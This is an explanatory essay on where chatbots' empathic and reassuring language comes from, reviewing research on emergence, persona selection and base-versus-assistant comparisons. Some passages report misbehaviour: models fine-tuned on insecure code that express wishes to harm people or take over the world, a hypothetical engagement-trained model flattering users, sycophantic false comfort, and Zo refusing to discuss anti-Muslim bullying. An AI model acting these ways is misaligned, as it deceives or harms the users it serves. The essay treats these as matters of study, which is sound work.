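# Empathy and Reassurance in Large Language Models: By-product of Training or Deliberate Design

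## What counts as empathy, emergence and design in a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on LLMs. People use them for help with code and spreadsheets, and also tell them about failed exams, break-ups and frightening diagnoses. The chatbots tend to reply kindly, naming the person's feeling, calling it understandable and often adding that things will work out.

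People disagree about where that kindness comes from. Human writing is full of people consoling one another, so a model that learns to predict it may also learn to console. Developers also train their models to give replies that people like, and people may like being comforted. Or a company may have decided that its product should be warm. Discussions often reduce these possibilities to a choice between "emergent" and "designed" behaviour, but both terms need clear definitions before evidence can show which applies.

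Design was easy to recognise in early chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and filled in a template. If someone typed that they were unhappy, a rule could return "I am sorry to hear you are unhappy". Weizenbaum had written that line in advance, and anyone could find it by reading the script. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places ELIZA at the start of a line of conversational agents, running to Amazon's Alexa, that their makers deliberately designed to draw out or project empathy. Nobody can find a corresponding line in a modern LLM, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters adjusted during training. Developers influence these parameters at several points, with very different degrees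 of control.

### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous corpus, most of it from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of Dolma, a fully published corpus of three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. The developer chooses the sources, the filters and the size of the model, but does not choose, sentence by sentence, which habits of speech the model will acquire. Companies with proprietary models usually keep the detailed data mixture private, so outsiders can rarely check how much consoling text it contains.

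Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. It may respond to a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with example replies. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations that human annotators wrote; newer models often learn from millions, some of them machine-written. The developer chooses who writes the examples, what guidelines they follow and which examples to keep after review. Sympathetic replies are more of a deliberate choice when the developer asks for sympathy than when it asks for helpful replies and happens to receive sympathetic ones.

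The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare several replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and give any reply a numerical score. The LLM then generates replies, and training adjusts it to favour those that score well, within limits that keep its language coherent. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the LLM on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. With either method, the developer chooses the annotators, writes their instructions and decides how strongly to train the LLM towards their preferences.

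In character training, the developer chooses personality traits for the model, such as curiosity or warmth, writes them down, and uses further examples or comparisons to train the model towards replies that fit them. Not every developer runs this as a separate stage.

The system prompt is text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation. It does not change the model's parameters. A line such as "be supportive" can change the model's persona (the character it enacts in text, with traits and a manner of speaking) for every user at once, and whoever wrote the line can delete it the same day.

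### Three replies to one message

Suppose a student types, "I failed my exam and I think I've ruined my life." A reply can address the feeling in this message, something like despair, or the claim that the student's life is ruined.

Empathic language is wording that recognises, reflects or validates a person's feelings. For example, a model might reply to a student who says their life is ruined, "That sounds crushing, and I can see why you're scared about what comes next." This reply doesn't address whether the student's life is ruined. It could still be wrong about the student's feelings, since they may be angry rather than scared.

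Telling a student who failed an exam "You haven't ruined your life. You'll retake it and everything will be fine" is reassurance. It is a claim that the student's fear is unfounded, and that claim can be false. The first sentence is very likely true, but the second depends on the rules of the course, the student's circumstances and a good deal of luck. A more careful reply would be that one failed exam rarely determines a career and that many courses allow a retake. This still reassures the student, with less risk of error.

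Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests. A chatbot is being sycophantic if it tells a user who failed an exam, "An exam that fails someone as brilliant as you is worthless, so don't bother with the retake." It has no evidence that the user is brilliant, and skipping the retake could do the user real harm.

A sycophantic model could also agree that the student's life is over. Reassurance contradicts the student, so a test that only counts how often a model agrees with its users would miss false comfort. But a cheerful promise about a retake is both reassurance and sycophancy if the student has explained that this was the last permitted attempt.

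### Feeling and wording

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into a cognitive part, working out what another person feels and why, and an affective part, feeling something in response. Cuadra and colleagues note that no definition is universally accepted. They quote one from Sober and Wilson that has three conditions: the other person feels an emotion, the empathiser believes they feel it, and this belief causes the empathiser to feel it for them. A chatbot that identifies despair in the exam message and answers it aptly is doing something like the cognitive part, but the affective part would require it to have feelings.

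Whether a machine can meet that requirement is an old question, and Cuadra and colleagues set it aside. They write that agents "display" empathy rather than "express" it, because expressing something means bringing out what was already inside. Researchers can likewise study where supportive wording comes from without settling whether the system feels anything. If a developer wrote "be warm" into the system prompt, that fact about the wording's origin holds whether or not the system feels warmth.

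Empathy is hard to measure even when only the wording is considered. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 tasks related to empathy from nine English-language datasets. Some datasets label specific behaviours, while others give a single overall rating. The researchers trained models on one task and then adapted them to another to see whether the tasks had anything in common. How finely a dataset defined empathy, and how closely its labels matched that definition, predicted the results better than sample size or the similarity of the texts. Two studies that both report "more empathic" replies may therefore be measuring different things.

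Readers also may not prefer a response that scores higher on empathy. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* scored five instruction-tuned models on specificity, emotional reflection (explicitly mirroring a feeling), affective word choice and diversity. Scores for reflection were much lower than for the other measures. DPO aimed at reflection raised the combined score, but human raters did not reliably prefer the new replies. Cuadra and colleagues found that the models they tested could display empathy but did poorly, compared with people, at interpreting and exploring the user's experience.

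### Four senses of "emergent"

In the weakest sense, a behaviour is emergent if the model learned it and no programmer wrote it as a rule. Almost everything an LLM does is emergent in this sense. In *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) sort through the competing uses of the word and observe that abilities that come from the pretraining data could just as well be called "learned properties".

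"Emergent" can also describe a by-product, meaning a behaviour that no one specified and that training did not reward for its own sake. Rogers and Luccioni consider a stricter definition, under which the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the behaviour, and they know of no evidence that any LLM has such a property. Comforting people is unlikely to meet this definition, because models can learn it from examples on the open web. Several of the datasets in Lahnala and colleagues' study consist of condolences and peer support that researchers collected from Reddit.

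Some technical papers use "emergent" for abilities that large models have and small ones lack. The word can also describe any behaviour that developers did not predict. Rogers and Luccioni sharply criticise a similar definition, which counts a property as emergent if the developers were unaware of it, even if the model was trained on it directly. Under that definition, developers who train an LLM at great expense could call a property emergent when they had only discovered something already on the web.

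These senses come apart once they meet particular cases.

| Behaviour | Learned, not hand-coded | By-product | Only at scale | Not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA's "I am sorry to hear you are unhappy" | No | No | No | No |
| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| A base model continuing a forum thread with condolences | Yes | Yes | Needs testing | Depends on the developer |
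| Sympathy that spread because raters preferred it | Yes | No | Needs testing | Depends on the developer |
| Warmth that a developer named and trained for | Yes | No | Needs testing | No |

A company can truthfully say that its model's warmth "emerged from training", meaning that nobody scripted the sentences, even if its staff deliberately trained the model to be warm.

### The dispute over scale

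The technical meaning of "emergent" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then climbs steeply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats the figures for a common example, three-digit addition: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. No one could have predicted the last figure from the first two. Wei and colleagues noted that better data might lower the size at which an ability appears. They also warned that a test with no partial credit can hide gradual progress.

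Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that warning into a full alternative explanation. Suppose the model's average error per token, its loss, falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which also changes smoothly. If an answer has k tokens and earns credit only when every one is right, the expected score is roughly p^k. With five tokens, models that get each token right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time would score about 3%, 17% and 59%. Counting wrong tokens instead gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which is a straight line. The models are the same in both cases. (The formula treats errors as independent of one another, which the three researchers concede is untrue; they offer it as an approximation.)

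"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the abilities earlier work had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. When Google's LaMDA models were rescored with a measure that gives credit for near misses, the jumps examined vanished. The paper concludes that some of the reported emergent abilities were artefacts, but it doesn't rule out genuine ones in LLMs.

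Critics have questioned the smoother metrics. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000, so a score based on wrong tokens may measure resemblance to the answer more than skill at addition. Some jumps in performance also persist under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams over the course of training. Performance rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain point, under both continuous measures and plain accuracy.

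Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports each side. Developers normally train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained many, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. On some tasks the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. As models grew, the chance that a run learned the skill rose gradually, but a graph showing only one run at each size could jump when neighboring runs fell in different clusters. Zhao and colleagues also retrained small commercial-style models 80 times for each mixture of data and found the same split on a multiple-choice exam, and the split remained under a continuous measure. If the pattern extends to full-size systems, two companies could train models in the same way and get different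 abilities.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that researchers are wrong to argue about the shape of the curve. In physics, emergence means that a system has reorganised, suddenly or not, so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. Engineers, for example, can work with the pressure and flow of a fluid and ignore its molecules. Evidence of emergence in an LLM would have to be a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to every parameter. For supportive replies, researchers might look for an internal state that tracks the user's distress, alter it, and see whether the wording changes. Berti and colleagues adopt much the same standard and report that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* still describes the suddenness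 of these abilities as contested.

The tests in this dispute mostly concern arithmetic, translation and exam questions, and little from them applies directly to comfort, but the point about metrics does. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* gives the simplest version, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with scale but the reported result flips from 0 to 1 when the score passes a cut-off. Similarly, a researcher who asks raters whether a reply is empathic, yes or no, could see a leap between two sizes of model where a ten-point scale would show a gradual rise. But if users also judge replies as either empathic or not, the leap matters to them even if the underlying change is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether people judge this way.

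### Three origins in place of two

Understanding the effects of scale would not fully explain why a chatbot comforts people. Distinguishing three origins of this behavior is more useful for explaining it than choosing between emergence and design.

Supportive wording may be a by-product of training. Krakauer and colleagues offer a physical parallel in quartz, which turns pressure into electric charge although this capacity was "never a target of design, learning, or selection". A base model that continues a bereavement thread with condolences is a similar case, because pretraining rewarded accurate prediction of such threads, and predicting them accurately meant producing condolences.

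Empathetic language may instead be a selected behaviour, one that became common because training rewarded it, whether or not anyone named it as a goal. For example, annotators told only to judge helpfulness might keep choosing replies that open with a kind word. The reward model would learn this preference and training would shift the LLM towards it, even though no company document mentions kindness. Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect if annotators include sympathy in their examples without being asked.

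A specified behaviour is one that developers named as a goal in a document, dataset, instruction or product plan. It does not have to be hand-coded. Developers were specifying behaviour in this sense before the current chatbots existed. Cuadra and colleagues report that Microsoft's representatives described Cortana, the company's voice assistant, as "supportive, helpful, friendly, empathetic".

One system can combine these origins, sometimes badly. Microsoft also built Zo, a chatbot trained to talk like a teenage girl and designed to avoid controversial subjects. Cuadra and colleagues recount that Zo answered "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and a question about what had happened. When the user added that the bullying was for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo refused to discuss any message containing a word such as "Muslim" or "Jew", though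 it would chat about Christianity. Withholding comfort from bullied Muslims was a by-product of the rule against controversial subjects, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone at Microsoft wanted it.

How a behaviour arose is a separate question from what the developer does after learning of it. A company might discover, from its own tests or from complaints, that its model promises failing students that everything will be fine. It can train the behaviour out, leave it alone or advertise it. None of these choices changes the behaviour's origin, but if it is still present after the discovery, its presence reflects a decision, which may not have been true before. A design document written before training is evidence of origin, while an internal report written after release shows what the company knew when it kept the behaviour. Knowingly keeping a behaviour may or may not amount to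 intending it, and the law has its own tests for that.

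## The theory that predicting human text is enough

If supportive wording is a by-product, pretraining must be able to produce it without help from annotators or product teams. The argument that pretraining can do this starts with what a model has to learn in order to predict text well.

### Why prediction leads to consolation

A pretraining corpus might contain a forum post by someone whose dog died last night, with a first reply that begins "I'm so sorry". In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty for "sorry" is 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% probability and 0.7 if the model gave it 50%. Training lowers the average penalty across the corpus, so it favours anything that helps the model predict condolences where people offer them.

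A rule linking "died" to "sorry" would help a model a little in predicting replies to a post about a pet's death. But "died" also appears in veterinary records, crime novels and questions about wills, where nobody is consoling anybody, and there the rule would make predictions worse. To do better, the model has to identify what kind of document this is and who is likely to be answering. Predicting the rest of the reply is harder. If the owner mentions waiting two days before calling the vet, people tend to answer the guilt as well as the grief, and a model that detects only the grief will give a low probability to "you couldn't have known". Keeping track of what sort of person is replying also improves predictions, since someone who opens with a joke about getting a cat is unlikely to finish tenderly.

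Andreas (2022) made the general version of this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A language model is trained only on text, without direct evidence of what the writers felt or wanted. Andreas argues that it can still infer properties of a passage's likely writer, and that these inferences shape the text it generates, much as intentions shape what people write. Andreas limits the claim to a narrow sense of modelling communication and calls the models of the time error-prone.

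*Whether, Not Which* (2026) looked for emotion inside the networks using probes, small classifiers that try to detect a property from a model's internal activity. The probes worked as well on base models as on the assistants built from them, and assistant training changed how emotion was encoded but didn't create the encoding. This supports the first half of the argument, but it doesn't show that a base model will respond kindly to distress, since a writer of cruel replies also needs to recognise distress.

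### A mixture of speakers

Whether a consoling reply appears depends on which speaker the model is imitating. In symbols:

P(reply | context) = Σ P(persona | context) × P(reply | persona, context)

The probability of this reply is a sum over personas. Each term is the probability that the persona is speaking, multiplied by the probability that it would give this reply.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the mixture of personas as an integral instead of a sum, because their personas include emotions, beliefs and goals that vary continuously. They show that minimising the prediction penalty is the same as minimising a standard measure of the distance between the model's output and the text in its corpus. With representative data and complete training, the model would therefore approach the true human mixture,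 though real training only approximates this.

The figures in the following example are invented. A user tells a model about a failed exam, and three personas could be answering.

| Persona | Chance of a consoling line | Weight at first | Contribution | Weight after helpful turns | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consoling | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| Technical | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
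| Hostile | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.176 | 1.00 | 0.398 |

The model initially produces a consoling line 17.6% of the time. After several helpful turns in the same conversation, the figure rises to about 40% because the model's weights on the personas have changed, even though each persona is as kind as before. By Bayes' rule, each persona's weight changes in proportion to how likely that persona was to produce the earlier turns. For this shift, the consoling persona must be about four times as likely as the technical one to produce those turns, and 45 times as likely as the hostile one.

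Kang and colleagues compared dialogue turns generated by base models with what people had written in Reddit threads and in two collections of chatbot conversations. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure of overlap on which 1 means the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable. The instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower when asked to play the human user. These results concern the human side of conversations and do not isolate comfort, but they suggest that the mixture is a fair description of a base model.

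### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to finished chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment research blog in February. They claim that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, based on the real people, fictional people and AI systems in its corpus, and that post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. In their view, people who use a chatbot are mostly interacting with that character.

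Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers. Besides Andreas, they cite an online writer known as janus, whose essay "Simulators" appeared in September 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues' *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). *Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains what was new in janus's essay. AI safety writers of the 2010s had debated systems that pursue a goal on their own, systems that follow orders and systems that answer questions. Janus argued that models like GPT were none of these, because they could simulate characters that have goals without being such characters themselves.

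*The Persona Selection Model* adds the idea that training examples act as evidence about the Assistant's character. Each example pairs a prompt x with a reply y. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the Assistant would answer x with y, and less weight to hypotheses that predict otherwise. Training still leaves a range of possible characters, so the conversation can go on shifting which one appears. Marks and colleagues also allow that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for using software tools. They discuss a stricter version, in which fine-tuning only does this reweighting, and judge it too strong for the evidence.

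This theory explains how a model could learn to comfort people as a by-product of training. Suppose annotators reward only patient, accurate answers about spreadsheets. Training then makes the model more likely to play characters who write such answers. If people who explain things patiently in human text also tend to console people who are upset, the Assistant will become more consoling, even though no annotator rated a consoling reply.

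### The evidence for it

The most striking evidence comes from models whose training on a narrow task changed their behavior on unrelated ones. In work that Marks and colleagues review, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, the training favors characters who would slip a vulnerability into code requested in good faith. A malicious character would do this, and a subversive or sarcastic one might, so the model also takes on other traits of these characters. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states.

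The explanation deserves some suspicion because it came after the result. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers rather than saboteurs, so if training had produced a sloppy but harmless assistant, the same theory could have explained that too. A defender can reply that the theory only requires training to make malice more likely, which it did. The bird-name result is more convincing evidence, because it is hard to see how the theory could have explained the opposite result. However, these experiments measured malice and anachronism, not how often a model consoles people.

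The behavioural evidence is that chatbots do things developers had no apparent reason to train. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-finished sentence about a secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive from stories about dangerous AI. Claude models express joy after fixing difficult bugs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such emotional language, and some of Gemini's outbursts seem to hurt its performance. Imitation of people is a reasonable explanation for this emotional language. But in these cases the chatbots are describing their own emotions, whereas empathic language describes the user's, and users have obvious reasons to reward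 it.

A third body of evidence comes from models' activations, the numbers passing through the network. Researchers can often find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, then "steer" the model by adding or subtracting that direction while it writes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such directions from base models early in pretraining and found that they still steered the finished assistants. It concludes that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. *The Assistant Axis* identified a direction, across several models, that measures how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

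The three researchers also point out a bias in this kind of evidence. Representations that survive from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than ones formed later. If so, researchers will keep finding inherited representations because those are the ones their methods can detect.

### Two rival accounts

One rival theory is that an assistant's manner comes from post-training. On this view, pretraining supplies vocabulary and examples, but a model can learn to comfort people dependably only from the developer's own examples and comparisons.

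*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which tried to build a desired persona into models from the first token of pretraining, offers some support. By the end of pretraining, a model treated this way scored 52.1% on a test called ConstitutionEval, against 49.3% for an ordinary one, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the gap between the two appeared only after fine-tuning on the persona. The early training did have some effect, since the treated models did slightly better throughout on a separate measure of misalignment, by 3.9 points on average. But post-training was needed to turn that effect into behaviour. Supporters of persona selection can accept all of this by saying that post-training elicited a persona the model had already learned. The stage at which the behaviour appears still matters a good deal to the question of who is responsible for a chatbot's manner.

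Post-training also changes some traits more than others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how strongly personas affected models' answers before and after assistant training. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but differences linked to gender shrank in all three tasks. Effects generally kept their direction, which fits the idea that they are inherited from pretraining. Because their strength changed unevenly, knowing a base model's personas would not be enough to predict how warm the finished assistant will be.

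The other, more radical rival theory holds that reward can create goals that belong to no imitated character. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without imitation. Marks and colleagues cite networks that reached superhuman play at chess and Go with no human games to learn from. They also describe a mild version in a chatbot. If a developer trains for user engagement, the model might learn a simple mechanism that tries out characters and settles on whichever one keeps the current user talking. It could be tender with a lonely user and flattering with a vain one. No single character would have engagement as a goal, but the system as a whole would behave as though it did.

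*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, grants that persona selection describes current models fairly well but argues that more reinforcement learning will erode it. A model trained to reason at length learns to generate several answers, compare them and keep the best. The essay argues that this process has nothing to do with personas, although a persona can influence which answers the model generates and which one it keeps. It also argues that reinforcement learning adds its own biases.

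Marks and colleagues share part of this doubt. They say it is an open question whether their account is complete, and one of their experiments shows why. They wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a dice problem of a kind it tends to choose, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water, which it tends to avoid. They then had the model continue the user's message and supply the result of the toss. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave the two results roughly equal odds. Post-training had therefore changed how the model continues a user's text as well as the Assistant's replies. The experiment can't determine whether the Assistant's preferences had spread to the model's other characters or the network had acquired preferences of its own.

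Marks and colleagues expect heavier post-training to leave more room for goals that come from outside any persona. Developers increased post-training substantially during 2025, but the researchers had not found the theory becoming less useful that year. They describe this as an intuition, not a measurement, and consider it plausible that the theory will become much less useful in the future.

### From human-like to kind

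*The persona selection model*, a short summary Anthropic published alongside the full post, says that "human-like behavior appears to be the default" and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it. The same page mentions that Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, so Claude's warmth is poor evidence that human-like behavior is the default.

Even if the claim is right, it doesn't explain kindness in models. People console each other in writing, but they also bully, sneer and change the subject, and a model that predicts human text well must be able to produce all of this. Kang and colleagues want to use base models to simulate human users for this reason, because real users are sometimes resistant or off-task and assistants imitate them unconvincingly. They add that base models can produce harmful text. Researchers have also found representations linked to cruelty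 inside the networks. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, who found an internal feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Chen and colleagues found a direction for "evil" that broke down into parts such as insults and psychological manipulation.

A model that imitates people may copy their ordinary faults as well. Marks and colleagues write that assistants may express frustration with users unless developers train them not to. People also reassure one another with claims they cannot know to be true, so a model that faithfully imitated kind people would sometimes promise a student that everything will be fine.

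Something therefore has to select the kind characters from the rest, and the format of a conversation partly does so. A base model given a transcript in which an assistant has been helpful will probably continue it with more helpful replies. Before post-training became standard, researchers made rudimentary assistants this way, and one group used a prompt of fourteen example conversations. Training for helpfulness may select for kindness more strongly, if the two go together in human writing. They often do, but a tax adviser or a reference librarian can be extremely helpful without mentioning anyone's feelings, and professional characters like these are the closest to the Assistant in the work on the Assistant Axis. Marks and colleagues report that the same research found that emotional conversations could push a model away from its Assistant persona. A character selected for helpfulness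 might then be least stable in the conversations where people want comfort.

Since the first chatbots, the training corpus has also come to include a great deal of web text by and about AI assistants. Marks and colleagues think this text influences the characters that newer models enact. If one company rewarded warmth in 2023 and its chatbot's replies spread online, another company's base model could later learn from them that assistants are warm. The second model's warmth would be a by-product of pretraining, but it would originate in behaviour that the first company had rewarded.

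### What each account predicts

The three accounts agree that finished chatbots often comfort people, so that observation can't decide between them. They lead to different expectations elsewhere.

| Test | Persona selection | Post-training installs the manner | Reward creates further goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Consolation is common in the right context, and so is cruelty in others | Consolation is patchy even in a favourable context | Consolation is possible, but no stable drive to give it |
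| Different developers | Similar warmth wherever training favours similar characters | Warmth follows each developer's examples and instructions | Warmth follows whatever each developer rewards, such as engagement |
| Training on unrelated traits | Comfort rises or falls with traits that accompany it in human writing | Comfort changes little | Comfort changes if it helps to earn the reward |

A fair test of a base model has to supply a suitable context. Given only a message about a failed exam, the model might continue the student's post, which would reveal little about how it would portray someone replying. Researchers would need to place the message in a conversation and vary the earlier turns. If persona selection is correct, the rate of consolation should then change substantially even with the parameters unchanged, as in the invented example.

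Comparing developers gives limited evidence about where warmth comes from. Two companies might produce equally warm chatbots because both chatbots drew on the same human characters, because the companies' annotators had the same tastes, or because one company trained on the other's output. A better test would be a developer that didn't reward warmth and filtered chatbot text out of its training data. Persona selection predicts that this developer's chatbot would still show some warmth, provided it was trained for a trait that kind people tend to have.

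Training on an unrelated trait is the clearest way to distinguish the accounts. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on patient answers about spreadsheets and another on curt but equally correct ones, removing every mention of feelings from both sets. They would then send each copy the message from the student who failed an exam. If the patient copy consoles the student more often, fine-tuning has changed what sort of character is answering, because neither set of answers contained an example of comfort.

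## Comparing models before and after assistant training

Several developers release both a base model and the assistant they made from it. A researcher could give both models the same message from a student who failed an exam and compare how often each replies kindly.

A brief search found no study that compares a model's empathic language before and after assistant training. The nearest, *EmpathyAgent* (2025), tests embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Llama-3-Instruct scored lower than its base model on three measures of overlap between its planned actions and the expected ones. In the paper's examples, however, the pretrained model usually took no action until the researchers fine-tuned it on the benchmark. Fine-tuning also made its dialogue more responsive to feelings. The overlap scores are a poor guide to how a chatbot would word its reply to the student.

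Researchers have compared models before and after assistant training on two behaviours related to empathy and reassurance: expressing distress and agreeing with users' mistakes. They have also looked for representations of emotion inside the models, and a few tested GPT-3 for empathy before ChatGPT existed.

### Starting both models from the same words

Assistant models are trained on a chat format in which markers separate the user's turns from the model's. Base models lack this training, so they need another cue that a reply should follow. Researchers can describe the conversation in the prompt ("The following is a conversation between a student and an assistant"), but the description affects the result. For example, describing the assistant as supportive prompts the model to write supportive replies.

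Prefilling is a way around this. The researcher writes the opening of the reply, gives it to both models and scores only what each model adds. After an opening such as "Thanks for telling me about the exam. I think", any sympathy comes from the model. An opening such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds" instead tests whether the model keeps up a sympathetic tone that the researcher set.

The method has a cost, which shows up when the probability of a reply is split in two:

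P(whole reply | message) = P(opening | message) × P(rest | opening, message)

Prefilling fixes the opening, so it measures only the second factor, how often a model stays sympathetic after a sympathetic opening. In a hypothetical example, an assistant opens sympathetically 90% of the time and continues sympathetically in 85% of those cases, while the figures for its base model are 10% and 80%. With a sympathetic prefill, the two models would look almost alike, at 85% and 80%. Without the prefill, the assistant would produce a fully sympathetic reply about 77% of the time and the base model 8%.

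A polite opening also makes a base model more likely to write as a polite character, so a model that continues it kindly may be much less kind with other prompts.

### Distress in Gemma, Qwen and OLMo

The most complete comparison using prefilling concerns distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (March 2026) investigated reports that some chatbots show distress when they fail at a task. They asked assistants from seven model families to answer questions and solve puzzles, many of which were unsolvable, and then rejected the answers over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A reply from Gemma, Google's open-weight model, that included the words "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem" scored 6. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma reached a score of 5 or higher, compared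 with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

To find out which training stage was responsible, the researchers took 20 of Gemma's high-frustration replies, ten to number puzzles and ten to text questions. They cut each puzzle reply in two places: after 20 tokens, where the tone was still neutral, and at the first emotional word. For text questions they used only the later cut, because the early one led to very little emotion. Claude then paraphrased the openings so that Gemma's own phrasing would not bias the results. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit) each wrote 50 continuations for each prompt and opening.

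| Family | Base model: high frustration on text questions | Effect of post-training on frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8% | Increased it |
| Qwen | 5% | Reduced it |
| OLMo | 14% | Reduced it |

On the puzzles, no base model averaged more than 1.5 out of 10. The clearest difference came with the neutral openings, where Gemma's assistant reached high frustration in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%. The Qwen and OLMo assistants never reached high frustration from these openings.

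All the openings came from conversations in which Gemma's assistant had already become frustrated. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the line of thought, which may suit that assistant better than the others and could exaggerate the rise in Gemma. This explains the fall in the other two families less convincingly, since each of those assistants scored below its own base model on the same openings. The scoring seems adequate for differences of this size, because when GPT-5-mini rescored 260 replies, 78% of its scores were within a point of Claude's.

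How much of this applies to comforting language is a matter of judgement. The distress in these replies is about the model's own performance, whereas empathic language is about the user's feelings, and a developer might train a model to express less distress but more empathy. The OLMo result therefore doesn't show that post-training made OLMo less sympathetic. It does seem relevant to empathy that three developers' base models were fairly similar in their emotional wording and that post-training made them differ more. Very little post-training may be enough to change how a model expresses emotion. Soligo and colleagues applied DPO to Gemma with just 280 pairs of puzzle replies, one calm and one frustrated in each, and high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across their evaluations.

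The Gemma result also suggests that post-training can strengthen emotional language the developer never asked for, so by-products don't come only from pretraining. Google probably didn't want an assistant that expresses despair over arithmetic. Perhaps its annotators liked apologetic replies and training exaggerated the tendency, or perhaps the expressions of distress accompanied some other trait that they rewarded.

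### GPT-3 before the chatbots

All three base models came out well after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they may have learned from the chatbot text that Marks and colleagues describe in newer corpora. Empathy in these models would therefore not show that human-written text alone can produce it.

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, doesn't have this problem. Before GPT-3, *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018) reported that raters did not find large conversation models trained on spontaneous internet conversation very empathetic. It introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds, and training on these conversations improved the models' replies. These results are weaker evidence against the prediction theory than they appear, because the models had no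 prompt describing the speaker as kind.

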